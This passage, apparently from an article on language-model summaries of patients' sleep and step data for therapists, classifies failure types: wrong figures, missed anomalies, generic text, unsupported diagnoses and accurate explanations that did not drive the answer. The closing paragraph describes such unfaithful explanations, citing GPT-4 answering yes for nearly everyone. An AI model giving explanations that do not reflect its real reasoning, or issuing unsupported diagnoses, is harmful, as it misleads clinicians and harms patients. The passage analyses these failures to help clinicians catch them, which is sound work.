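| Wrong figure | "Sleep fell to 3.0 hours on day 3" | Yes, if the reader looks up that value |
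| Missed anomaly | "Steps stayed near 8,000 on most days" | Yes, if the reader looks beyond the text |
| Generic paragraph | "Changes in sleep can affect mood" | Only by showing that the text points to nothing on it |
| Unsupported diagnosis | "This pattern indicates depression" | No |
| Correct account that didn't drive the verdict | "Sleep fell to 4.0 hours on day 3, so the answer is yes" | No, the chart confirms the account |

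A wrong figure often does little harm in conversation. The therapist asks about a bad night, the patient doesn't remember one, and they move on. It does more harm when it informs a decision. If a patient is considering stopping a medication and the therapist reads that average sleep has improved by an hour when it hasn't, they may decide to continue the medication for no good reason. At the Washington study's rate of one faulty response in four, this would happen regularly unless software checked the figures first.

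If the text leaves out an anomaly on day 3, the therapist won't know to ask what happened that night, because there is no sign that anything is missing. Yet this is one of the easiest failures to catch, because a drop from 7 hours of sleep to 4 is obvious on a plot. Clinicians are likely to notice it if they look at the plots before reading, as the eight did in their interviews, but not if they read the text instead of looking at the plots.

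A generic paragraph wastes a minute of the therapist's time and can also lead them to think the model has examined the data and found nothing unusual. Therapists can recognize such a paragraph without the chart by asking whether it would also fit their previous patient.

An unsupported diagnosis can do lasting harm. A therapist who reads "depression" before meeting the patient may pay more attention to signs that fit it, and if the text becomes the basis for an intake summary, the label may stay in the record after everyone has forgotten where it came from. The therapist can't check the label against the chart, which shows sleep and steps but no diagnosis, and so has to talk to the patient. The interviewed clinicians said they would base their diagnoses on direct contact with patients anyway, which is the right safeguard as long as the label hasn't already influenced the conversation.

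When an explanation reports the figures correctly but those figures didn't determine the model's answer, the harm depends entirely on whether the clinician uses the answer. A therapist who only wants to know about the short night isn't misled, because the short night is real. But a clinician deciding whether to screen someone for depression may check the figures, find them all correct and trust the answer more. That trust would be misplaced if the model answers yes for nearly everyone, as GPT-4 did when its prompt included the diagnostic criteria.
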